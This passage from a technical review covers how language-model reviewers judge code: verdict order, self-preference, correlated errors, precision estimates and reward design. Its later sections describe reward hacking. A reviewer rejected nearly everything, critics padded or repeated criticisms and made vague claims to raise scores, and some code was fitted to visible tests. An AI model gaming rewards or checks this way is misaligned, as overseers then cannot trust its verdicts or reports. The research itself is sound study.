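Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, but every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and this was also true on the other two benchmarks. The models usually accepted fewer buggy programs with the longest prompt, but sometimes this reduction was much smaller than the increase in correct programs rejected. On the basic Python problems in MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

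The verdict came first in all three prompts, so writing the explanation could not have led the models to a rejection. The request itself must have changed the verdict. Perhaps a prompt that describes what to do about a fault suggests that there is one.

The order of the reason and the verdict matters because a model rarely changes a verdict it has already written. Mahmud tested the effects of order and tracing separately on the three models that had improved when they traced the logic before giving a verdict. Putting the reason first, without asking for a trace, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking for a trace after the verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by a point.

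When the verdict came before the explanation, some answers contradicted themselves. For one module, Gemma 4's verdict was "correct", but its explanation went through the logic and ended with the conclusion that the module computed the opposite of what the specification required. A checker should therefore treat the verdict and the explanation as separate claims. Repeating the question helps little, because 93–94% of the modules got the same verdict in all five of Mahmud's repeated runs.

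A proposed fix can at least serve as evidence. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the specification. They then revised the rejection according to the results:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Revised verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Correct |
| Passes | Fails | Correct |
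| Fails | Passes | Buggy |
| Fails | Fails | Ask again, up to twice, using only the benchmark's tests |

The average rate of wrongful rejections across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 points for any model. Much of this improvement is unsurprising, because the method uses the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who has those could accept a passing program without asking a model.

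The method can also dismiss a true claim. Suppose a model reports that the merge function changes the caller's list (claim 5) and proposes sorting a copy instead. The fixed function returns the same results as the original, so both versions pass on inputs that do not expose the lost end, and the revised verdict is "correct" even though the claim is true.

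## How model-written code changes the check

A witness input proves that a program has a bug whether a person or a model wrote it. Who wrote it matters when a checker has to guess where the bugs are, or treats agreement as evidence. Models may make different mistakes from people, so tests that suit human code may miss more of the mistakes in model-written code. A model that reviews its own code may also overlook what it overlooked when writing it. Differences in length and style don't affect whether a claim is true, so a checker can ignore them.

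### OpenAI's comparison of Codex and human code

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Pull request authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

They also tested how the reviewer's recall depends on its compute budget. The test set contained issues that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed. The reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, consistently found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in model-written code, and its recall fell faster on model-written code as the budget shrank. Recall measured on human-written code with a generous budget may therefore not hold for a quick review of an agent's work.

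The test set cannot reveal bugs that both the earlier and the current reviewer miss. This matters because the Codex reviewer and the Codex code writer are the same underlying model. If its code contains 100 serious bugs and review models never notice 40 of them, the test set can include only the other 60. A reviewer that finds 48 of those 60 has a measured recall of 80% but a true recall of 48%.

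The two groups of changes differ in more than authorship. Developers may give Codex different tasks than they do themselves, and they may know its code less well than their own. Even familiar code can be hard to judge. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described comments that seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right, even though Trębacz had written the code.

Abandoned changes could explain part of the gap between 46% and 53%. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that GitHub projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of humans', and that most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, not flaws in the code. If acceptance rates at OpenAI were similar and code authors acted on comments only for changes they later merged, the difference in acceptance rates alone would lower 53% to about 49%. The 46% is therefore weak evidence that comments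 on Codex's code are less accurate.

People also review ag
 
ents' changes differently from human-written ones, which affects the supply of known bugs. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the pull request's author was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. More discussion therefore doesn't necessarily mean more bugs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, but some of those rounds may have been spent instructing an agent.

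If only the person who requested a change looks at it, fewer of its bugs are likely to be recorded. That makes it especially risky to treat claims that match no recorded bug as false alarms.

### Reviewers on model-written and official solutions

Cihan and colleagues tested reviewers on the 164 official solutions to HumanEval problems and on 492 solutions written by ChatGPT, Amazon CodeWhisperer and GitHub Copilot, in versions from around January 2023. The table shows the results when the reviewers also saw the problem descriptions. A reviewer "spoils" a correct program if the version it suggests fails the tests.

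| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on model-written programs | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| Right verdicts on official solutions | 42.07% | 66.67% |
| Correct model-written programs spoiled | 10.43% | 13.53% |
| Official solutions spoiled | 9.96% | 12.40% |

The first two rows are not comparable, so GPT-4o's much higher score on model-written code does not show that it judges that code better. All the official solutions are correct, while 258 of the 492 model-written programs are wrong. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 52% on the model-written set and 0% on the official one.

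The verdicts could have come out this way even if authorship had no effect. If GPT-4o accepted 42% of the correct programs in both sets, it could reach 68.5% on the model-written set by rejecting 92% of the wrong programs. Gemini could get its two scores by accepting 67% of the correct programs in both sets and rejecting 61% of the wrong ones. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison because they involve only correct programs, and in those rows authorship makes hardly any difference.

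A better experiment would use correct and wrong programs written by both humans and models for the same tasks. Cihan and colleagues looked for human-written code with tests and a similar mix of right and wrong programs, but found none. A reviewer can also do well on model-written code simply because a weak model wrote it. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 easily recognized errors in weaker models' solutions to problems those models could not solve.

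### Fault types in matched comparisons

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C with model-written versions. Three models per language wrote their own implementation of each function from its signature and the short description in its documentation. Static analysers then checked all the versions for defects and security weaknesses.

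The models' functions had about half as many lines and half as much branching as the human ones. Their defects were simpler and more repetitive, such as unused parameters, while human code had more of the problems typical of mature projects. The models' code also had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but in C, human code had more of the high-severity findings. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covered only Python and Java and also found more hard-coded debugging in the models' code.

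These results are counts of analyser warnings, not of wrong outputs, and a program can have many warnings and still return the right results. The comparison also favours the human programmers, who could see the rest of the project, while the models had only a short description. Most of the models are old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, but Improta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set chosen because its tasks tended to produce such problems. The analysers reported defects in the model's code for about two thirds of the tasks and security issues for about a third.

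An unused parameter is worth testing because it may mean the model ignored a requirement. Suppose the merge function takes a second argument, `gap`, and has to merge intervals that are at most that far apart. If the code never uses `gap`, it returns the same result for `[[1, 3], [5, 6]]` whether `gap` is 0 or 2. The specification requires `[[1, 6]]` when `gap` is 2, so one of the two calls exposes the bug. If changing the parameter never changes the required result, the warning is only about tidiness.

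In the study, the models' code had less branching than the human code, so the study provides no evidence that models add needless defensive branches. Current coding agents, which see whole projects, may behave differently. Such branches hardly matter when checking claims about wrong results. For example, an unnecessary check for an empty list would not change what the merge function returns for any permitted input.

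### Misread requirements

*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) classifies 5,072 bugs in code written by seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The most common type was misunderstanding the task or getting its logic wrong. On HumanEval problems, 54.4% of these errors were failures to handle unusual inputs. The models are long outdated and the study has no human comparison, so it cannot show that models misread tasks more often than people do. It is still useful for its examples of bugs a checker may face.

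In one example, a function has to return the list with the highest sum from a list of lists. The model's code starts with a highest sum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a higher one. This works for the example in the task, where all the numbers are positive, but for `[[-3], [-1]]` the function returns nothing, while the reference returns `[-1]`. A checker who knows that the code came with passing examples should concentrate on inputs unlike them.

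A checker can easily mistake an ambiguous task for a misreading, as another example shows. The task was to "convert a given tuple of positive integers into a single integer", and its example turned `(1, 2, 3)` into `123`. The model's code multiplies the running total by 10 and adds the next number, while the reference joins the digits. Both return 123 for the example, but for `(1, 20)` the model's code returns 30 and the reference returns 120. Dou and colleagues count the code as wrong, but neither the sentence nor the example specifies how to handle numbers with more than one digit. A claim that the code is wrong would therefore be undecided under the rules for open specifications.

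The reviewer needs the original task to detect that the model misread it. If the reviewer has only the code, it has to infer the purpose from a program that may contain the mistake. A summary by the model that wrote the code can contain the same misunderstanding. In the experiment by Cihan and colleagues, both reviewers did worse without the problem descriptions. The checker should also derive the expected results from the original task before reading the model's summary.

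### Code fitted to visible tests

One of the categories that Dou and colleagues use is "test-case-driven" code, which reproduces the examples in the task but ignores what the task actually asks for. The following function does this for the interval example:

```python
def merge_fitted(intervals):
    first, second, *rest = intervals
    return [[first[0], second[1]]] + rest
```

The code always joins the first two intervals and leaves the others alone. For `[[1, 4], [3, 6], [8, 9]]`, it returns the right answer, `[[1, 6], [8, 9]]`. It returns the same answer for `[[1, 2], [5, 6], [8, 9]]`, which is wrong because none of those intervals overlap. A reviewer's claim that the code "only works for the example" is testable, and one new input is enough to confirm it.

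Passing tests that the model could see or run is weak evidence that its code is correct. The earlier bound on the failure rate, about 3/*n* after *n* passing tests, assumes that the tests did not influence the program. If an agent edits its code until all 3,000 tests in a suite pass, the result does not show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The checker should draw new inputs after the code is final and hide the inputs and their results from the model. If the program passes 200 of 200 visible tests but only 150 of 200 new ones of the same kind, it probably fits the visible tests too closely.

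People can also fit code to tests, and the evidence here doesn't establish whether people or models do it more. But fresh inputs take little effort to use when a reference implementation is available, so it makes sense to use them for all code whose author had access to the tests. They also help detect patches that pass a benchmark's tests but behave differently from the reference fix.

### Library calls and comments

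Models sometimes call functions that do not exist. In the 2024 taxonomy, misuse of library functions was the most common kind of bug that crashed programs at runtime. One program called `sort()` on a tuple, a Python sequence that has no such method. Newer models still make basic errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors by seven models and concludes that even larger commercial ones often make simple but consequential mistakes. The paper does not compare the models with human programmers.

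Running the program exposes a call to a nonexistent function only if the input reaches that line, so a call in a rarely used error handler can go undetected through thousands of tests. The checker should look up the function in the exact library version that the project uses. For a call to `sort` on a tuple, `hasattr(tuple, "sort")` returns `False`, which confirms that the method doesn't exist without a full run. A reference implementation that doesn't use the library can't help check whether the function exists.

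Asking another model is less reliable, because the reviewer can itself be wrong. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models review material written by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers made 1,995 comments that matched none of the planted errors. A keyword search classified 136 of these (6.8%) as claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. Nobody validated this classification, and the material included tutorials and presentation scripts as well as code. Still, a reviewer whose training data ends before a library's latest release could easily make this mistake.

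Comments in the code can mislead reviewers in the opposite direction. Suppose that a model writes this line in the merge function:

```python
            out[-1][1] = end  # keep the larger end
```

The comment describes what the line should do, not what it does. A critique that says the line is correct because it "keeps the larger end" may only be repeating the comment. Dou and colleagues found that wrong programs tended to contain more comments than correct ones, so a well-explained program is not necessarily more trustworthy.

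*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) shows that misleading cues added to a program, such as a statement that the code is correct or an appeal to the author's authority, can change a model's verdict. In one example, a model rejected a wrong program but accepted it after an appeal to authority was added. To test for this, a checker can delete the comments from a copy of the code and ask for another review. If the verdict changes, the comments may have influenced it, although a single changed answer could also be random variation. The reviewer must still receive the full specification, because the deleted comments may have contained requirements that appear nowhere else.

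### When programs share mistakes

A checker who lacks a reference implementation may ask a model to write one. If the same model wrote the reviewed code, both programs may contain the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

Suppose two programs answer yes or no, and each is wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of inputs and both are right on 81%. They agree on 82% of inputs, so the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is 1/82, or about 1.2%. Now suppose both are wrong on the same 8% of inputs, and each is wrong alone on another 2%. Both are right on 88%, so they agree on 96%, and the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is 8/96, or about 8.3%, barely below the original 10%.

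Experiments show that shared mistakes are common. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In the new experiment, five coding agents with 23 models wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 initial tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

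Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The task included deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 3, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5. If the given radius were 4, these programs would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

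Comparing programs was still useful. When Ron and colleagues let every group of three programs vote on the answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs. That is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together within each language, so the remaining failures probably come from the shared mistake. The experiment covers only one specification, and people made shared mistakes on it too, so it doesn't show that models are more prone to them than people are.

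### How much the choice of model matters

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 contest problems. They compared how many tests two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> of *T* tests, the expected overlap is

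*E* = *F*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub> / *T*

They then divided the difference between the observed and expected overlap by its standard deviation. For example, if each program fails 6 of 30 tests, the expected overlap is 1.2, so an overlap of 5 is about 4.3 standard deviations above chance.

The average overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Programs by the same model overlapped more than programs by different models, especially on edge cases. The formula treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of the overlap may only reflect that certain tests are harder for every program. But inspecting the code also showed programs that failed different sets of tests often had the same underlying fault.

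The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. Asking for an unconventional solution hardly reduced the overlap. Voting among five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. A checker who needs a second reference should therefore use a different model, not just a different prompt.

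Studies conflict on whether stronger models share more errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their set had fewer errors in common with other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions, with more similar errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The measures differ, because the multiple-choice study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, while two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. Neither study measured reviewers, so it is safest to check how much the errors of the models in use overlap.

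### Reviews by the same model and by another

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family tend to miss the same errors unless the reviewer has an external specification. This is plausible given the shared mistakes in programs, but the direct evidence from code review is mixed.

In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The table shows the results for the Python modules when Claude reviewed them in a new session and when GPT-5.4 did.

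| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 36.7% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 37.2% |

Claude had the higher F1 score, even though only GPT-5.4 was given the original request. Without the request, GPT-5.4's score fell to 29.8%. Claude made fewer comments that matched no planted error, but it also found slightly fewer errors. Better knowledge of its own code or leniency towards it could explain this.

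The experiment is a poor test of blind spots because, according to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions. A model may recognize errors it inserted on purpose more easily than those it made without noticing. With only ten modules, the difference between the reviewers could also be due to chance. The automatic matching is crude, since it could credit a comment for its line number alone.

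Reviews by different models found somewhat different errors. Across all 30 items, two Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%. One review by each model found 85 of the 150 errors, and two Claude reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors while the mixed pair found 82. The benefit may therefore come mostly from adding a better reviewer, not from combining two models.

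The results from OpenAI don't resolve the question. The Codex reviewer may have had lower recall on Codex's code because the two share blind spots, or because the known issues in that code were harder to find. Many OpenAI engineers run the reviewer before they submit a change, which would remove some of the easier bugs.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference means that a model judges its own work more favourably than equally good work by others. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) defines a score that can help measure it:

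bias = average of (*J* − *O*)

where *J* is 1 if the model accepts a program and 0 if it rejects it, and *O* is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs by each of two models pass their tests. If a reviewer accepts 60 of its own programs and 52 of the other model's, its bias is 0.10 for its own code and 0.02 for the other's.

The difference of 0.08 suggests self-preference but does not prove it, because bugs in the reviewer's own code may be harder to notice. Having a third model judge the same programs helps separate the two explanations. If it shows the same difference, the bugs are probably harder to find. A bias of 0 doesn't mean the verdicts are right, since wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs can cancel out.

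*Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes another test, which labels one of two programs as written by a model from the judge's own family and checks whether the label affects the judge's choice. Removing the author's name from the code is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't rule out self-preference, because a reviewer could still prefer its own code for its familiar style.

### Evidence from outside the models

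Hints from a conventional analysis program can help model judges find errors they would otherwise miss, because the hints don't depend on what the judges notice. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 model-written programs in COBOL, an old business language. The judges alone detected about 45% to 63% of the errors. With the hints, the best judge detected up to 74%.

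The interval example shows why at least one expected result should come from outside the models. Suppose the specification now states that an interval excludes its end, so `[1, 4]` and `[4, 6]` must stay separate. A model writes a merge function with the common comparison `start <= out[-1][1]`. It uses the same comparison when asked for a reference, and it approves the code when asked to review it. Both programs return `[[1, 6]]`, so differential testing finds no difference, however often the checker repeats it. A person who applies the new rule to this input gets `[[1, 4], [4, 6]]`, which proves both programs wrong.

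## From verdicts to precision, recall and a decision

The checker marks every claim as confirmed, refuted or undecided, and the undecided claims make the critique hard to score. In an invented example, a reviewer makes 200 claims about 50 programs, each with one known bug. The checker confirms 60 claims, refutes 50 and cannot decide the other 90.

If all the undecided claims are false, precision is 60/200, or 30%. If they are all true, it is 150/200, or 75%. With *c* confirmed, *r* refuted and *u* undecided claims:

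*c* / (*c* + *r* + *u*) ≤ precision ≤ (*c* + *u*) / (*c* + *r* + *u*)

Leaving out the undecided claims gives 60/110, or 55%, but this figure is accurate for all the claims only if undecided claims are true as often as decided ones. They may well not be, because a reference settles some kinds of claim much more easily than others.

A better way to narrow the range is to audit a random sample of the undecided claims. Suppose a person with more time and access to the project's developers examines 30 of them and finds that 18, or 60%, are true. This suggests that about 54 of the 90 undecided claims are true, so the estimated precision is (60 + 54)/200, or 57%. If only 6 of the 30 were true, the estimate would be 39%. Leaving out the undecided claims gives 55% in either case.

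With only 30 claims in the audit, the share of undecided claims that are true could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. This puts precision between about 49% and 64%, still a much narrower range than 30% to 75%. The auditor has to draw the sample at random, since people choosing for themselves would probably pick the claims easiest to settle. If the audit leaves some claims open, the precision estimate is again a range. For example, 18 true, 7 false and 5 open claims would put it between 57% and 64.5%.

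Recall is simpler here because each program has one known bug. If the reviewer finds 32 of the 50, its recall is 64%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share *p* measured on *n* cases, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.64 and *n* = 50, it runs from about 50% to 76%, so 50 programs are too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

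### Duplicates, clusters and severity

Suppose that 40 of the 60 confirmed claims describe known bugs. The reviewer found only 32 different known bugs, so 8 of these claims are repeats, which count towards precision but not recall. Song credits each planted error at most once per review and treats every unmatched comment as a false positive, so a second correct comment about the same error apparently lowers precision. It seems fairer to merge claims that describe the same fault before calculating precision, as long as the checker merges repeated false claims too.

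Claims about the same program are also not independent evidence. A reviewer that misreads one specification may make several false claims because of it. If each program has *m* claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between the truth of two claims about the same program, the variance of the measured precision grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With four claims per program and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 200 claims give about as much information as 105 independent ones. If the checker had decided all 200 and found 57% true, the margin of error would be 9.5 percentage points instead of 7.

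The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of *ρ*. The checker draws 50 programs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping all the claims about each program together, then recalculates precision. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Pereira and colleagues resample their 174 pull requests this way, and compare two reviewers on the same pull requests rather than by their separate averages. By this test, self-criticism significantly raised the number of known bugs that GPT-5-mini found, whichever model judged the matches. GPT-5.2's gain of 2.9 to 5.7 points could have been due to chance. The study's intervals may be too narrow for predicting results on other projects, because so many of the pull requests come from Django.

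Long critiques can also dominate pooled precision. If 4 of 20 claims about one program are true, and both claims about another are true, the pooled precision is 6/22, or 27%, while the average of the two precisions is 60%. The pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen claim is true, so it matters more to someone who reads every claim.

Precision and recall count a bug that loses data the same as one that produces a misleading error message. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, gives critical findings a weight of 4, high-severity findings 2, medium 1 and low 0.5. The table applies these weights to the 32 bugs found in the invented case.

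| Severity | Weight | Known bugs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| High | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Medium | 1 | 20 | 14 |
| Low | 0.5 | 10 | 8 |

The known bugs have a total weight of 75 and the ones found have a weight of 42, so weighted recall is 56%, compared with 64% unweighted. The weights are a judgement, and two reviewers could rank differently under other weights, so the counts for each severity level are worth publishing too. The severity of a known bug should come from its record, because a reviewer that assigned severity itself could raise its score by labelling its safest claims critical.

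### When a comment is worth showing

Precision alone doesn't determine whether developers should see a reviewer's comments. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI expressed their rule for showing a comment as a formula for its net benefit:

*P*(correct) × *C*<sub>saved</sub> − *C*<sub>human verification</sub> − *P*(incorrect) × *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>

They give no values for the costs. Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does a further 15 minutes of damage, for example through a needless change. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, the benefit is

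60*p* − 10 − 15(1 − *p*) = 75*p* − 25

This is positive when *p* is greater than one third. In general, the threshold is the verification cost plus the false-alarm cost, divided by the saving plus the false-alarm cost.

In the invented case, the audit gives enough information to make the decision. Before the audit, precision could have been 30%, with each comment wasting 2.5 minutes on average, or 75%, with each saving about 31. The audit's range of 49% to 64% is entirely above the threshold, and at 57% each comment saves nearly 18 minutes.

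Some kinds of comments may not be worth showing even when average precision is high enough to justify showing them all. Suppose that 120 of the claims concern wrong results and 80% of these are true, while the other 80 concern speed and only 22.5% are true. Overall precision is again 57%. Showing all 200 saves about 59 hours, but showing only the claims about wrong results saves 70.

The threshold also depends on how long a comment takes to check and how much time it saves if it is correct. If a comment reports a security flaw that would take ten hours to clean up, a 4% chance of being right is enough. A comment that comes with a witness input might take two minutes to check instead of ten, which lowers the original threshold from 33% to 23%. But a correct remark about style that saves only five minutes is never worth ten minutes of checking. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about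 typos in the comments of a personal research notebook.

The formula can be used on individual comments only if *p* is trustworthy. A reviewer's stated confidence can serve as *p* only if it matches the results of earlier checks, so that, for example, about 70% of the claims it rated at 70% were true. The costs also vary between teams. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust the balance through written instructions, which range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

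### Checkers for training and reviewers for developers

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used to train a code-writing model should differ from the reviewer that developers see. During training, nobody spends ten minutes verifying each comment, and a missed bug may reward the model for writing bad code. If the verification time falls to zero and the false-alarm penalty to 5, while the saving stays at 60, the threshold drops from 33% to about 8%, so an over-sensitive checker can be the better choice.

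The training checker's extra information can also change a verdict. If the hidden tests for the merge task require touching intervals to merge, the training checker can reject a program that keeps them apart. A deployed reviewer that sees only the open specification has no basis for calling the same program wrong, and should at most ask what the author intended.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both purposes could fail in both, and that a model that learns to pass such a checker may start to write overly cautious or stylized output. This seems most likely when the false alarms follow a pattern. If the checker flagged every function that sorts a list in place, the model would learn to copy lists whether or not the task required it, whereas random false alarms would mostly slow its learning.

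The evidence is mixed on whether strict errors do less harm than lenient ones. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain access-control decisions, where they could calculate each explanation's true quality. For the same amount of error, checkers that scored too generously did more damage than those that scored too harshly. The direction held when they repeated the experiment, but the size of the difference remained uncertain. They also cite a study of school mathematics in which false negatives (presumably meaning correct answers marked wrong) did more damage than false positives. Neither study concerns code, so OpenAI's tolerance for false alarms in training is reasonable but not firmly supported.

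### Critique-Coder

A score can also serve as a reward for training the critic. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a programming problem and a candidate solution, and asked for a critique ending in a judgement of "true" or "false". The reward was 1 if the judgement matched the label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the rest of the critique.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, trained on different mixtures of the two kinds of task. The averages cover five benchmark scores, and the hard problems come from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that requires using many libraries.

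| Share of critique tasks in training | Average score | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 | 20.9 |
| 0% (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 45.7 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 23.0 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 22.3 |
| 100% | 44.5 | 17.6 |

Training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and on average slightly worse than no training. Ruan and colleagues suspect it made the model inclined to judge solutions instead of writing them. The 20% mixture did best, although they used one of the five benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, to choose which version of the model to keep. Without that benchmark, the mixture still leads ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.2 points.

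All these scores measure how well the model writes code, so they don't show whether its critiques improved. One further experiment tests the critiques more directly. The model trained on the 20% mixture wrote ten solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution. The researchers then picked the solution with the most "true" judgements, but this didn't raise the success rate. The model was judging its own work, which may be harder for it than judging another's.

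The labels also had a flaw that a critic could learn from. Some correct programs fail tests only because they run out of time, so Ruan and colleagues labelled a program "true" if it passed more than 80% of its tests. With 30 tests, a program that fails five is labelled "true" even if a real bug causes the failures, and a critic that finds the bug and answers "false" gets no credit.

### How a reviewer can exploit the score

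A reward for correct verdicts is the same whether the model diagnosed the bug or guessed. Deng and colleagues saw the effect of this in a trial run for their reviewer, Arbiter. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so a model could get most of the reward by rejecting everything. During the run, the training reward rose, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model's average number of tool uses per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. The researchers changed the reward to credit executable evidence as well, but the final version still gives no credit for a correct explanation.

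The same gap between verdicts and reasons appears in other tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models chose the better of two answers and explained why. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%. Rewarding only the choice would reinforce all of these flawed critiques.

Even without such guesses, a model can stop learning from a verdict reward. In one run by Arunkumar and colleagues, the model soon gave the right decision nearly every time, whatever reasons it cited. Their training method, like CTRL's, compares the rewards for several answers to the same question. When those rewards were equal, the model had nothing to learn from, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

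Rewarding recall instead encourages long lists. Wang and colleagues first rewarded their model for covering the points in a human critique. The model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised the reward but lowered its benchmark results. Arunkumar and colleagues saw a similar result with a reward for citing every relevant reason. The reward reached 0.974, while the true quality of the explanations was 0.692, slightly lower than before training. With CriticGPT, the same problem appears in code as a tradeoff between catching bugs and inventing them.

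An F1 score, which combines recall with precision, penalizes padding only if the matching is careful. When Wang and colleagues trained their model for longer with such a score, it began to repeat identical criticisms, so they told the judge to look for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

A reviewer can raise any score that penalizes only refuted claims by making vague claims instead. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case replaces its 50 refuted claims with warnings that something "may fail on some edge cases", and the checker can't decide any of them. The upper limit on precision rises from 75% to 100%, and precision calculated without the undecided claims also reaches 100%. The lower limit stays at 30% because the checker hasn't confirmed any more claims.

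Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a reward with this weakness for critiques of general answers. A model lists the key points that a good critique should cover and labels each as correctly covered, missing or misstated. Incomplete coverage counts as missing. If *m* points match, *u* are missing and *e* are misstated, then:

- precision = *m* / (*m* + *e*)
- recall = *m* / (*m* + *u* + *e*)

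A critique that covers four of ten points correctly, misstates four and omits two has an F1 score of 0.44. If the four misstatements were vague enough to count as missing, the score would rise to 0.57. Penalizing errors more than omissions is sensible, but the formula also leaves out any invented criticism unrelated to the ten points.

### Rewards that pay for evidence

One remedy is to check the reasons as well as the verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score the proof. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model to rate whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as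 rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Part of this rise may have come from the verifier learning to write what the second model rates highly.

For security flaws, *From SFT to RL* (2026) likewise reports that rewarding a correct analysis of the cause works better than rewarding the label. *VULPO* (2025) grades the location of a flaw against the lines the fix removed, and the explanation against the published description. This helps catch bare guesses, but it can wrongly penalize a reviewer who points to a different line that is equally responsible.

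CTRL rewards a critique based on the repair that follows it, which also makes a verdict alone less useful. But in experiments on school mathematics, *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewards based only on the original and revised answers could make critics either too cautious to prompt corrections or so aggressive that they caused correct answers to be changed to wrong ones.

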